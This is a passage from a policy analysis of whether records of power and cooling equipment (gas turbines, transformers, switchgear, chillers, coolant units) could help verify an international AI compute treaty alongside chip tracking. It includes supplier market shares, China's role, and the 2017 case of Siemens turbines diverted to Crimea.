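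Even after chips had spread, they would be closer than transformers to what a treaty limits, but negotiators would find it harder to define which chips count. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition in US export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance density or whether the maker markets it for data centers. The United States has already had to revise that definition. Scher and Thiergart also worry that someone could pool large numbers of gaming processors for one training run. A megawatt is the same whichever chip uses it, but the chip definition would probably need revising more often with more makers and more designs.

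### The chip supply chain is narrow

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to watch to monitor AI chip production, so a treaty signed now would have little reason to begin with transformers. That should remain true for at least a couple of years. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make in 2028, its output that year would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

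If many countries had their own chip factories, the argument would fail completely. Other kinds of diffusion would weaken it less. A single rival supply chain, such as China's, might consist of only a few factories, and inspectors could watch them if the government agreed. If chips had spread through smuggling and resale, inspectors could still track new production and would lose track only of the chips already sold. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server lasts five years on average, so a hidden stockpile, unlike a stock of old transformers, would shrink substantially within a decade if no new chips reached it.

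A fallback within the chip industry is to track chip-making machines alongside the chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect a secret chip factory to be larger and easier to detect than the secret data centers it would supply. These machines are a more obvious second thing to track than transformers. But SMIC makes Huawei's chips on older machines, which are more common and already in China. Scher and Thiergart themselves warn that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make chips, which would bypass the factories that inspectors know about.

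### What diffusion does to enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten's three enforcement tasks show where equipment records could be useful.

Preventing escape from monitoring means ensuring that no monitored facility breaks the rules. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips, instruments would measure power and network traffic, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared computations. If doubts remained, inspectors could shut a facility down by cutting its power. Koopmanschap and Barten think this can work however low the legal limit is, because the inspectors already have access to the chips.

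Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means ensuring that every new chip covered by the treaty ends up in a monitored facility. This depends on the chip supply chain being narrow.

Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that their owners have not declared. If no new chips go missing, inspectors have to complete this search only once, when the treaty takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first of the tasks to fail as the legal limit falls, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings.

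Chip diffusion would break the control on new chips. More unrecorded chips could then go to undiscovered sites every year, so the search for hidden chips would never end. The treaty would depend on that search, which is the task its inspectors would be worst at. This is a better reason to look for a second means of verification than any general doubt about chip tracking.

Equipment tracking could partly replace the control on new chips, because a state that installs thousands of chips has to power and cool them, and the parties could investigate or block suspicious equipment orders. It could also give inspectors delivery addresses to visit when they search for hidden capacity. It would add little inside monitored facilities, where the parties would rely on meters and switches.

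The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare hardly consider power or cooling equipment. The comparison sorts their measures into 34 types, of which 15 concern escape, 11 acquisition and 8 hidden capacity. None of these types covers controls on such equipment, although two proposals include export controls on chip-making equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten do mention sales records and building permits as ways to find facilities, but they don't say whose sales they mean. One of the eight proposals, by Baker and colleagues, makes a brief suggestion about data center suppliers that such a broad classification could easily miss. None of the eight gives a reason for rejecting controls on power or cooling equipment, so researchers have probably paid the idea little attention.

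### Equipment as a cross-check

In their appendix, Scher and Thiergart conclude that international agreements would probably benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips. They expect monitoring chips to be more reliable when a state is trying to cheat, but think monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the government faces weaker opponents.

This leads to a middle position, in which chip records are the main evidence and equipment records are used to check them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues works roughly this way, with satellite images and electricity data as the check. Inspectors would visit any site with unusually high power use, including aluminum smelters, to make sure that nobody had turned it into a data center. Scher and colleagues rate chip sales records as very useful for international verification of clusters as small as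 16 H100-equivalents, but they give power monitoring that rating only for clusters of at least 10,000.

Epoch AI already makes estimates of this kind from public information. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its analysts sometimes infer a site's computing power from visible cooling equipment. When they know how many chips a site has, they multiply that number by the power each chip's server draws, which is more reliable but needs information that is harder to get. For the Huawei site, they combined satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment with company disclosures and data on chip supply. By September 2026, the 86 sites they had covered held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Because they concentrated on large, visible sites, their coverage is weak evidence about hidden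 ones.

A mismatch between declared chips and power capacity is much more informative when the declaration exceeds the capacity than when it falls short. The 100 MW site described earlier can power about 64,000 H100s. If a state declares 90,000 there and says they are all in full use, about 26,000 must be idle or somewhere else. If it declares only 40,000, the spare capacity might power a hidden cluster, but the owner could also be running conventional servers or planning to expand.

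A small error in the assumed PUE can hide many chips. When Epoch AI lacks better information, it assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. If inspectors learned that the Huawei site can draw 238 MW in total, they would estimate 170 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.4, but 198 MW at 1.2. The 28 MW difference could power Huawei chips equivalent to about 13,000 H100s.

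The cross-check is less useful for whole countries than for individual sites, because a small percentage error in a large total can equal the power use of several sites. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, after multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. If the right multiplier were 2.3, the total would fall by 2.4 gigawatts, enough for ten sites the size of Huawei's.

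Equipment records would also become more important once chips had spread. Today, inspectors could compare a state's declaration with both its equipment and the sales records of foreign chipmakers. If the state made its own chips, inspectors would have to rely largely on its word, and equipment records would be one of the few outside checks left.

### Where the positions divide

How much weight to put on equipment depends on five questions:

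1. Do so few companies make this equipment that a treaty could monitor most of the supply?
2. Can inspectors follow a transformer or chiller to a particular AI data center, and tell it apart from one that went to a factory or hospital?
3. Do grid connection records reveal sites that a government wants to hide?
4. Can buyers avoid the monitored equipment by using substitutes or buying from new factories?
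5. How small can a facility be and still matter to the treaty, and would anyone notice it at that size?

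## How concentrated the suppliers are

No market for power or cooling equipment is as concentrated as the market for AI chips. Heavy gas turbines come closest, since three companies hold about two-thirds of the world's capacity to make gas turbines. Dozens of companies make large transformers, and even more make switchgear and cooling equipment. China can make nearly all of this equipment itself, so an agreement that covered only Western suppliers would miss most of what China builds.

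The usual measure of concentration is the concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest few companies. The table gives a ratio only where there is a usable estimate. Market research firms publish shares for switchgear, chillers and coolant distribution units, but they define these markets too differently for their figures to be comparable. The numbers of makers in those three rows are rough counts for 2026.

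| Equipment | Main makers | Share of the largest | Main home countries | Recent entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | About 5 large designers, most of them using one manufacturer, TSMC | TSMC alone makes most advanced chips (2024) | United States, Taiwan | Huawei and other Chinese designers that use SMIC |
| Heavy gas turbines | 3 dominant, out of 26 makers of gas turbines of all sizes | Top 3: about 66% of capacity for all sizes (about 2026), about 90% of heavy-duty orders since 2015 | United States, Germany, Japan | Doosan (South Korea), Dongfang (China) |
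| Large transformers | Dozens | Leading makers together: 30–40% (undated, weak estimate) | Japan, Germany, United States, South Korea, China | Astor (Türkiye), which plans a US factory |
| Switchgear | About 5 global groups and dozens of regional makers | No comparable figure | France, Germany, Switzerland, United States, China | South Korean makers in the US data center market |
| Chillers | About 10 | No comparable figure | United States, Japan, China | LG (South Korea) in data centers |
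| Coolant distribution units | More than 20 | No comparable figure | United States, France, Taiwan, China | Schneider Electric, Carrier and Trane |

### Gas turbines

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan have led the turbine market for decades. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* covers 26 manufacturers with 44 assembly plants and attributes about 66% of total capacity to these three. *Leading three manufacturers providing two-thirds of turbines for gas-fired power plants* (Martos, 2024) found that they had almost the same share of turbines for gas plants then under construction.

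Argus Media reports a much higher figure, about 90% of heavy-duty turbine orders since 2015. Heavy-duty turbines are the large machines designed for power plants, so the figure excludes smaller turbines, where there is more competition. It also averages over a decade in which some newer makers had barely started selling.

Inspectors could plausibly monitor 44 plants, though that is more than twice the number of chip factories that Scher and Thiergart counted. If only the three leading suppliers reported their sales, a buyer with something to hide could buy from another, so inspectors would learn about most ordinary orders but perhaps none of the suspicious ones.

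The 23 smaller makers hold the remaining third of the market. BloombergNEF expects annual capacity to grow by 35 gigawatts (GW), to 102 GW, by 2030, which puts it at about 67 GW today. The smaller makers' share is therefore about 23 GW a year, enough for 230 data centers of 100 MW each, without spares. BloombergNEF expects the leaders' share to rise to roughly 70% by 2030, but the smaller makers' capacity would still grow to about 31 GW. A violator would then have more options even though the market was more concentrated.

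Several of these smaller makers are winning large orders. South Korea's Doosan took 13% of new heavy turbine orders in the first quarter of 2026, according to *燃气轮机第二梯队争抢AI电力缺口* (Wang and Xu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) put its share at about 2.5% for 2024. Doosan is clearly no longer marginal, though a few big contracts can swing a single quarter. Italy's Ansaldo has also returned to the US market with an order for eight turbines in Texas, its first for a new American power plant in 30 years (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026).

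In China, Shanghai Electric and Dongfang both make heavy turbines. Dongfang developed a 50 MW model itself and now exports it. In August 2026 it also shipped a much larger turbine to Cambodia, a Mitsubishi design that it builds under a partnership. Mitsubishi, a Japanese company, may know how many of these Dongfang makes, which would give it a partial view of Chinese production, though not of Dongfang's own model. Russia, Iran and India also have turbine makers, which mostly work from foreign designs.

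Supply is concentrated in large turbines, which a small hidden data center needs least. Ten thousand H100s need about 16 MW, too little to justify buying a 300 MW turbine. In the second quarter of 2026, Baker Hughes, an American oilfield equipment company, sold 76 turbines in North America with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW, an average of 17 MW each. Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines, Japan's Kawasaki and Germany's MAN also sell smaller turbines. According to JPMorgan figures cited by Wang and Xu, orders for turbines between 3 and 20 MW nearly tripled in one quarter, from 2.3 to 6.4 GW.

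Aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, are an exception among smaller turbines. They can start quickly and fit on a trailer. GE Vernova and Baker Hughes together had about 85% of this market in 2024, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Market Report*, and both build their products around GE Aerospace engines. A reporting rule for GE Aerospace would therefore cover most new aeroderivative turbines, but a buyer could avoid it by ordering an industrial turbine of the same size from another company.

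Equipment makers sometimes sell to other equipment companies. Jereh, a Chinese company that started in oilfield services, buys turbines from makers such as Siemens Energy and sells complete generating units to data centers. Its orders for this equipment had passed $3.1 billion by July 2026. An agreement would need reports from such companies too, since they deal directly with the data centers.

Turbine records would mostly cover the United States. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) reports that US buyers ordered 51 GW of heavy turbines in 2025, out of slightly more than 100 GW of turbine orders worldwide. China got only 3.2% of its electricity from gas that year. It has about 164 GW of gas plants, any of which could supply a data center without a new turbine order, but a Chinese developer would more likely connect to the grid.

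### Transformers

The best figures on large transformers are broken down by country, not by company. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) values world trade in power transformers above 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA) at $13.5 billion in 2023. For a data center, one MVA is roughly one megawatt. China supplied a quarter of that trade, and South Korea, Türkiye and Italy together supplied another quarter. These shares exclude transformers that countries make for their own use, and a factory's output is counted under the country where it is located, regardless of who owns it.

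Hitachi Energy, a Japanese-owned company based in Switzerland, is the world's largest transformer maker, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). MarketsandMarkets' *Top Power Transformer Companies* puts the leading makers' combined share at 30–40%. MarketsandMarkets, which sells market research, doesn't say how many companies that covers, so the figure is a rough guide at best. But the true share would have to be more than one and a half times this estimate to match the 66% that three companies hold in turbines.

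Makers build large transformers to order, so they normally know the customer before they start, which helps a verifier. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* counts more than 80,000 types of transformer in use by US utilities, so a factory can rarely build large units for stock. Every large unit also passes through a high-power test laboratory, where an inspector or a camera could count it.

These advantages weaken as the transformers get smaller. The IEA notes that industrial buyers generally order smaller, more standardized equipment than grid operators do. A 15 MW data center could use a transformer of about 20 MVA, and far more factories can make one that size than one for a gigawatt campus. A treaty with a reporting threshold low enough to include such a site would therefore have to cover many more companies.

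The United States depends heavily on foreign transformer makers. RMI estimates that American factories met only 20% of domestic demand for large power transformers in 2025, and about half of demand for the smaller ones used in local distribution. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) says that the country lacks the capacity to make transformers for the highest grid voltages. Most of its imported power transformers come from Mexico, Europe and South Korea. Suppliers there could tell an inspector a good deal about new American facilities even if the US government did not.

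### Switchgear and cooling equipment

Schneider Electric, Siemens, ABB and Eaton sell switchgear almost everywhere, alongside many national manufacturers. It is hard to tell from trade figures which company made a particular unit. Mexico supplied 40% of US switchgear imports by value in 2025, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*. The coalition, which lobbies for American manufacturers, concluded that these were not Chinese goods passing through Mexico. Many probably came from Mexican plants owned by the same global groups. China's direct share was 6%, down from 14% in 2020.

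Data centers are also changing how they distribute power. Nvidia is promoting a design that converts the supply to 800-volt direct current at the edge of the building and sends it straight to the racks. Golden, in *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem*, names Delta, Eaton, Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Flex and LiteOn among the companies building the equipment. Only four companies build most of the converter stations for long-distance direct-current lines: Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Electric. That market would be much easier to monitor, but data centers don't need converter stations.

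Large chillers come mainly from Carrier, Trane and Johnson Controls in the United States, Daikin in Japan, and Gree and Midea in China. Most of these companies have factories in several countries, and their chillers also cool airports, hospitals and office towers. Europe has its own specialists in data center cooling, such as Stulz.

Coolant distribution units are the newest of these markets and probably the most open. A unit consists of pumps, a heat exchanger, filters and controls, all of which many industrial companies know how to make. Vertiv, nVent, CoolIT, Boyd, Delta and China's Envicool are established suppliers. Schneider Electric made a serious entry into the market by buying the American maker Motivair, and Carrier and Trane have added the units to their ranges. Few buildings other than AI data centers and supercomputer sites need liquid cooling on this scale, so a verifier could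 learn more about a buyer's purpose from these purchases than from purchases of the other equipment. Unfortunately for the verifier, these units are also among the easiest of the equipment for a new company to make.

### Narrower stages further up

Even when many companies make a finished product, they can all depend on a few suppliers. In the chip industry, TSMC and its rivals all need machines from ASML, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Some stages of the supply chain for power and cooling equipment also have few suppliers.

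The blades nearest the flame in a gas turbine are the hardest parts to make. Foundries cast many of them as single metal crystals, because hot metal tends to fail at the boundaries between crystals. Two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, are the leading suppliers to Western turbine makers, and they also supply jet engine makers. BloombergNEF lists these blades, along with large forgings and specialty alloys, among the inputs that now limit turbine deliveries more than final assembly does.

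A foundry knows which turbine model a blade fits and which company ordered it, but usually not where the finished turbine will go. Replacement blades are more informative, because a turbine that runs continuously needs new hot parts every few years and someone has to deliver them to a site or a repair shop. However, that evidence would arrive long after the data center had started operating.

The cores of most large transformers are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals are aligned so that it loses little energy as the magnetic field reverses. Only a few companies make it, including China's Baowu, Japan's Nippon Steel and South Korea's POSCO. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only producer in North America. Golden and the IEA both have China as the largest producer, but Golden puts its share of world output at 56% and the IEA at around a third. Neither explains its figure in enough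 detail to tell which is closer, and they may be counting different years or grades of steel.

Monitoring the steel would reveal almost nothing about individual data centers. Golden puts Cleveland-Cliffs' capacity at 240,000 tons a year. If a 20 MVA transformer needs 15 tonnes, which is a rough assumption, it would use about 1/16,000 of that one producer's annual capacity. The steel also goes into the small transformers common on streets.

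Tap changers and bushings are more closely tied to individual transformers. An on-load tap changer adjusts a transformer's output voltage while current is flowing. Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen of Germany is the leading specialist, and Hitachi Energy and China's Huaming are major competitors. A high-voltage bushing is the insulated tube that carries a conductor through the transformer's metal tank. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, several independent firms and a number of Chinese companies make bushings.

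Both parts normally go to the transformer factory, so their makers may never learn where the transformer ends up. The makers' records could still help inspectors audit the factory. If the factory reported 100 transformers with on-load tap changers but had bought 130 tap changers, it would have to account for the other 30. Some might be spares or stock for next year. The check would miss transformers without on-load tap changers, including many of the smaller units inside data centers.

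Chiller compressors offer a similar but weaker check. The biggest chiller companies build many of their own compressors, while smaller ones buy from specialists such as Denmark's Danfoss. Its oil-free compressors are popular in data centers because they use less electricity, but they are also common in other large buildings.

So monitoring a component maker would rarely reveal a hidden site. But it could reveal that an equipment maker was hiding part of its output, if the component maker was honest and not controlled by the same government.

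### China's position

China's share of world transformer capacity is hard to estimate. China had a quarter of the export trade in 2023, but its share of production is probably much larger, because Chinese factories also supply the world's largest electricity system. The Coalition for a Prosperous America notes that China built as much power capacity in four years as the entire US grid has. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge*, part of a November 2025 report to Congress, describes China as a leading producer of transformers and other transmission equipment.

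Two figures for China's share of US transformer imports cover different goods. The commission finds that China supplies more than half of US imports of low-voltage transformers. The coalition finds that China's share of all US transformer imports fell from 27% in 2020 to 10% in 2025, but this figure uses a broad customs category that also includes chargers and power supplies. Some Chinese equipment may also arrive through Vietnam, whose transformer exports to the United States have grown almost exactly in step with its imports from China.

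The coalition also cites an estimate from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that US utilities imported more than 8,000 "high-power" transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. All the Chinese goods in that broad customs category were worth only $3.6 billion in 2025. Even if the 8,000 transformers made up that entire total, they would have cost an average of $450,000 each. The largest units cost millions, so most of these were probably much smaller.

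China could equip its own data centers without foreign help. It makes transformers, switchgear, chillers and coolant distribution units, and it leads the world in transformer steel. For many years it imported tap changers and bushings for its highest-voltage transmission lines, but data centers connect at lower voltages, where Chinese suppliers have long been established. China is weaker in the largest and most efficient gas turbines, but its data centers mostly don't need them.

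Data centers are also a small part of the market for China's power equipment makers. The commission reports that data centers used 166 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.7% of the country's electricity. A high projection for 2030, 600 terawatt-hours, would be at most 4.6%. A few transformers for a secret site would be hard to notice among orders for factories, railways and solar farms.

A US-China agreement would need reports from Chinese manufacturers. If only companies based in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea reported, inspectors would get a fairly full account of American construction, since the United States buys most of its large transformers abroad. In China, they would learn only about the occasional imported part and whatever foreign companies sold there. Such an agreement would favor China, so the United States would have good reason to reject it.

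Reports from Chinese factories would also matter for other countries. Latin America gets nearly two-thirds of its imported power transformers from China, according to the IEA, and China is a major supplier to Africa. If a company tried to build an undeclared data center in either region, a Chinese manufacturer might well have the delivery address for its transformers.

Foreign-owned factories in China would not solve the problem. Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy both make equipment there, and their head offices may hold some of the sales records. But Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without government approval. An agreement would need explicit permission from Beijing for the reporting, and inspectors in the factories to check that the reports were true.

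The United States would have a related worry about a shared register. Chinese companies already know which American utilities bought their transformers, and in some cases where the utilities installed them. The register would extend that knowledge to other suppliers' equipment, so the US government would probably demand a way to keep the details from the Chinese government.

### Leverage and visibility

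Having few suppliers can give leverage, which is the power to refuse a buyer who has nowhere else to go. It can also give visibility, which is knowledge of who bought the equipment and where it went. Verification depends mainly on visibility, although debates about supply chains usually concern leverage.

Leverage disappears as soon as one capable supplier refuses to cooperate. Visibility is less fragile in one respect, because a government can order every manufacturer on its territory to report, however many there are. Having more manufacturers makes auditing cost more, and more of the reports will be wrong. Visibility depends most on how many governments take part and whether they enforce the reporting rule.

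The chip industry currently offers both, and an agreement would lose much of both at once if chips spread to countries outside it.

Heavy turbines give the United States, Germany and Japan considerable leverage over countries that depend on gas. A refusal to sell would work only if Italy and South Korea joined in and China declined to fill the gap. Suppliers also have a good view of the turbines they have already sold. Siemens Energy expects its current equipment business to bring it about €30 billion in service work over the next 20 years, so its engineers will visit many of these machines regularly. Withholding spare parts would be a slow punishment, though, since a turbine might run for years before it needed them, while the 64,000 H100s in the earlier example would take only about fifteen months to reach the loosest proposed training limit.

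Turbine contracts don't always show early on where a plant will be built, or whether it will be built at all. By mid-2026, GE Vernova had contracts for 116 GW of turbines, but 63 GW of that was reservations for production slots. The company converts a reservation to a firm order only once the project is further along. A report made at the reservation stage might therefore name a developer that had not yet chosen a site, or that would never build.

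Large transformers give little lasting leverage because too many countries make them. The present shortage creates some leverage, and the IEA reports that many buyers can find only one supplier with room for their order, but this will last only while the factories are full. Large transformers could be tracked well if perhaps a dozen governments required reports, since each unit has a known buyer. Switchgear, chillers and coolant distribution units give almost no leverage, and a register of them would likely have gaps because so many factories and resellers would need to report.

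China makes more than 98% of the type of lithium-ion cell that data centers and grid storage increasingly use, according to Coalition for a Prosperous America. This gives Beijing great leverage but gives inspectors almost no visibility, because the same industry also supplies enormous numbers of batteries for electric cars and home storage. A data center operator who wanted to avoid notice could also use lead-acid batteries, which still provide roughly 90% of the backup power in US data centers.

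Suppliers with leverage can sometimes use it to get information about their buyers. In 2025, the commission reports, companies applying for Chinese licenses to import critical minerals faced demands for sensitive business data. An agreement could do this openly by letting manufacturers sell only to buyers who declared the site and accepted inspection. This might work for turbines, since a buyer who refused would have few other options, but a transformer buyer could more easily find a factory in a country outside the agreement.

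Refusing to supply this equipment would also affect more than AI capacity, unlike refusing to supply AI chips. A country denied transformers may be unable to connect a hospital to the grid. Any government taking part in the refusal would face strong pressure to make exceptions, and data center developers would try to qualify for them.

No government appears to restrict exports of transformers, turbines, switchgear or cooling equipment to limit another country's AI development. Existing trade restrictions have other purposes. Western governments control the technology for casting single-crystal turbine blades because fighter jets depend on it. The United States puts tariffs on Chinese electrical equipment and limits Chinese content in subsidized battery projects to protect its industry and reduce its dependence on China.

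China's ban on gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 is a more relevant example, because gallium is used in some of the power electronics in data centers. China produces about 99% of the world's supply in its basic form, and by May 2025 the price in Rotterdam had risen by more than 150%. But the ban was part of a wider dispute over technology and trade, and China suspended it in November 2025. The ban showed China's leverage over a material, but it didn't help anyone learn where data centers were being built.

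US policy is moving toward making and buying more equipment. In January 2026 the Department of Energy received $375 million to strengthen the domestic supply of transformers and other grid components, and in April the administration invoked the Defense Production Act, a law for expanding industries that matter to national defense. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) studies how weaknesses in the supply of electrical equipment make it harder to meet AI's demand for power. Negotiators who wanted to use this equipment for verification would have to persuade governments to impose reporting duties on industries they are trying to expand.

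## Whether equipment can be traced to an AI data center

To use an equipment record, an inspector has to know which machine it describes, where that machine is now and what it is for. Large turbines and transformers are easy to identify and fairly easy to track until installation, but thousands of other buildings use them. Liquid-cooling parts are much better evidence of a site's purpose, but they are harder to track. AI chips have a clear purpose but are hard to locate.

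### Identifying a machine

Nearly all of this equipment leaves the factory with a serial number that the maker can match to an order. But nameplates are easy to swap, so it matters whether an inspector could recognize the machine without relying on the nameplate.

A large transformer can probably be traced to an AI data center. The factory measures each unit's losses and electrical resistance before shipping it. Many buyers also ask for a frequency response test, in which engineers send signals of many frequencies through the windings and record the output. They repeat the test on arrival to check that nothing shifted during transport. Small differences between windings change the result, so it could help identify a particular transformer. But an inspector would have to disconnect the transformer to repeat the test, and two units of the same design can give similar results.

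Turbine makers put serial numbers on the rotor, the casings and many of the blades because they have to replace parts on a schedule. Anyone who opened a turbine could therefore identify it even if its nameplate were false.

Smaller equipment is harder to identify individually. Factories test switchgear for insulation, chillers for leaks and cooling performance, and coolant distribution units for leaks and flow. These tests show that a unit works, but they don't distinguish it from others of the same model.

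### Following a machine to a site

A large transformer travels without its oil or bushings, usually with a recorder that logs shocks and often its position. A 20 MVA transformer, which might serve a 15 MW data center, is far lighter and attracts less attention. A coolant distribution unit can be shipped on a pallet.

Installing the equipment brings outsiders to the site. A crew has to reassemble a large transformer, pump the air out of its tank and fill it with oil. Turbines take longer to install, and the maker's engineers usually align and start them. Chiller makers commonly send a technician for the first start, often because the warranty requires it. Local contractors install most switchgear and many coolant distribution units, and the makers of this equipment may know only which distributor bought it.

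After that, turbines are the easiest to track. The large manufacturers run monitoring centers that receive data from customers' turbines around the clock, and a turbine in constant use needs a major inspection every three or four years. An inspector can therefore use a service contract to get the site's address, a log of running hours from which to estimate its electricity use, and the names of technicians who have been inside.

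A transformer has few moving parts and may run for decades with little maintenance beyond sending oil samples to a laboratory. Chillers need regular service visits, and operators in the European Union must keep records of refrigerant leak checks on larger units. Coolant distribution units need filter changes and coolant tests, which the site's own staff can do.

All of these sources depend on the owner's cooperation. An owner can disconnect remote monitoring, and many operators do so for legitimate security reasons, so a machine that stops sending data isn't necessarily suspicious. The owner can also hire an independent repair company or train its own crew.

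### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

In 2017, four Siemens gas turbines turned up in Crimea, where European Union sanctions prohibited their use. Siemens should have been better placed than most manufacturers to keep track of its machines, because the turbines were power plant models of well over 100 MW each, Siemens held 65% of the joint venture that made them, and the contract named a single site.

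Russia had annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and the peninsula was short of electricity. The buyer, a subsidiary of the Russian state company Rostec, said the Siemens turbines were for a new plant at Taman, on the Russian mainland about 10 miles from Crimea. The contract required Siemens' written consent for any change of destination, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Siemens turbines were to be shipped only to Taman under contract* (2017).

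The press reported the plan before Siemens delivered the turbines in the summer of 2016. The Moscow Times (2015) relayed a report from the business daily Vedomosti, whose source said the equipment would go to Taman first and then to Crimea. Siemens told Bushuev (2017), in *Siemens sees itself as a victim in the Crimean affair*, that it saw the first reliable signs of a breach in September 2016, when work on the Taman plant had stopped. It then halted further deliveries. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Siemens chose to ignore the obvious*, in March 2017 the company was still withholding parts needed to run the turbines, while telling the press it had no reason to believe the turbines would go to Crimea.

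In July 2017, a person close to the project and a Crimean energy official told Reuters that two of the Siemens turbines had reached the port of Sevastopol from Taman, according to Fox Business' *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*. Siemens confirmed the move within days. Domain-b's *Siemens vows legal action as gas turbines diverted to Crimea* (2017) reports that the customer had given Siemens repeated assurances in the preceding months. Rostec replied that it had bought four turbines second-hand and modified them in Russia, but Siemens doubted that a second-hand market for such machines existed.

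Siemens soon acknowledged that all four turbines were in Crimea. It offered to buy them back, sued, and stopped delivering power equipment to state-controlled customers in Russia. The EU sanctioned three companies and three individuals, listed in Akin Gump's *Russia Sanctions*. In November a Moscow court rejected Siemens' request to impound the turbines, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. The new Crimean power plants started up the following year, so withholding parts and service delayed them at most.

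Siemens could easily identify its turbines, but it had no way to confirm where they were other than asking the customer. It also had a large market at stake, which may have discouraged it from checking carefully. The Kharkiv group says Siemens went ahead despite repeated warnings, which began about a year before it delivered the turbines. An inspection agency would have less reason to ignore such warnings.

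The most useful clue was that nobody was building the plant the turbines were supposedly for. Siemens then made it a rule in Russia to ship a turbine only after confirming that the agreed site was ready, and to have its own staff place the machine on its foundation. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule for large turbines and transformers. The rule would be expensive to apply to thousands of smaller units, and it wouldn't stop an owner from moving a machine later.

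Finding a hidden data center would be harder than finding the turbines in Crimea. Reporters knew where the turbines were likely to go, because Crimea needed electricity and was building power plants. A transformer diverted on its way to a steel mill could end up at a data center almost anywhere.

### Learning what a machine is for

A single order is weaker evidence of a data center when data centers buy a smaller share of the product. Growth in electricity use gives a rough idea of that share for turbines and transformers.

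Gartner forecasts that data centers will use 118 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, an average of about 13 GW. AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so growth on that scale needs roughly 19 GW of new capacity. If new turbines powered all of it, they would take up about 29% of the 67 GW that the world's turbine factories can make in a year, not counting spares. The share of turbines actually installed at data centers should be lower, since most sites use the grid. Orders could be higher for a while because developers are buying for later years.

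Data centers account for about 12% of the growth in world electricity use, which is roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. That percentage is a crude guide to their share of new transformer capacity. Replacement transformers and solar farms lower the share, while data centers' duplicate units raise it. The share is probably well above 12% in the United States and well below it in China.

Switchgear and chillers also have many uses outside AI data centers. Schneider Electric, which sells a wide range of electrical equipment, got about a quarter of its 2024 orders from data centers and networks. Central chillers serve 19% of US commercial floor space, according to survey data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

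In liquid cooling, by contrast, most coolant distribution units of this size go to data centers or supercomputers. Cold plates, the metal plates that carry coolant over each chip, are even more specific because manufacturers shape them to fit a particular processor. But cold plates usually go to the factory that assembles the servers, so their makers may never learn where the plates end up.

| Equipment | Suppliers | Who usually knows the site | Share going to data centers |
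|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbines | Few | Maker and service crews | Probably under 30% |
| Large transformers | Dozens | Maker and installers | Very roughly 12% |
| Switchgear | Many | Contractors | Minority |
| Chillers | About 10 large makers | Start-up technicians | Unclear, with many other uses |
| Coolant distribution units | More than 20 | Contractors, sometimes the maker | Most |
| Cold plates for AI chips | Many | Server assembler | Nearly all |

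Equipment is hard to track because the items with the fewest suppliers have many uses besides AI, while those made for AI come from many suppliers. AI chips are the exception, with few suppliers and one main use, which is largely why researchers chose to track them.

Combining records could help trace equipment to an AI data center. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognize these sites in satellite images by a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. Analysts could search a register for deliveries of the same combination to one address. Local permits can fill some gaps. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Permits would help less with a site built only for training, which can operate with few generators.

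Cryptocurrency mines would be hard to tell apart from AI data centers, because they also run large numbers of processors day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Some have since become AI data centers, including the site in Denton, Texas, that the cloud company CoreWeave uses. A buyer could therefore truthfully declare what a transformer is for, and the declaration could be wrong a few years later without anyone ordering another transformer.

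Even a site that is openly a data center may have an unknown operator. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. They could not identify an operator for 53% of them, or for 48% of those that reportedly involved AI. The projects without an identified operator tended to be smaller and made up 36% of the total investment. An agency with legal powers would identify more operators than researchers reading news articles, but it would start with many unknown.

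### How well chips can be traced

Chips are also hard to trace to specific facilities. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips mentioned earlier, 15.7 million have a known owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Both the 20.2 million total and the 15% figure need correcting.

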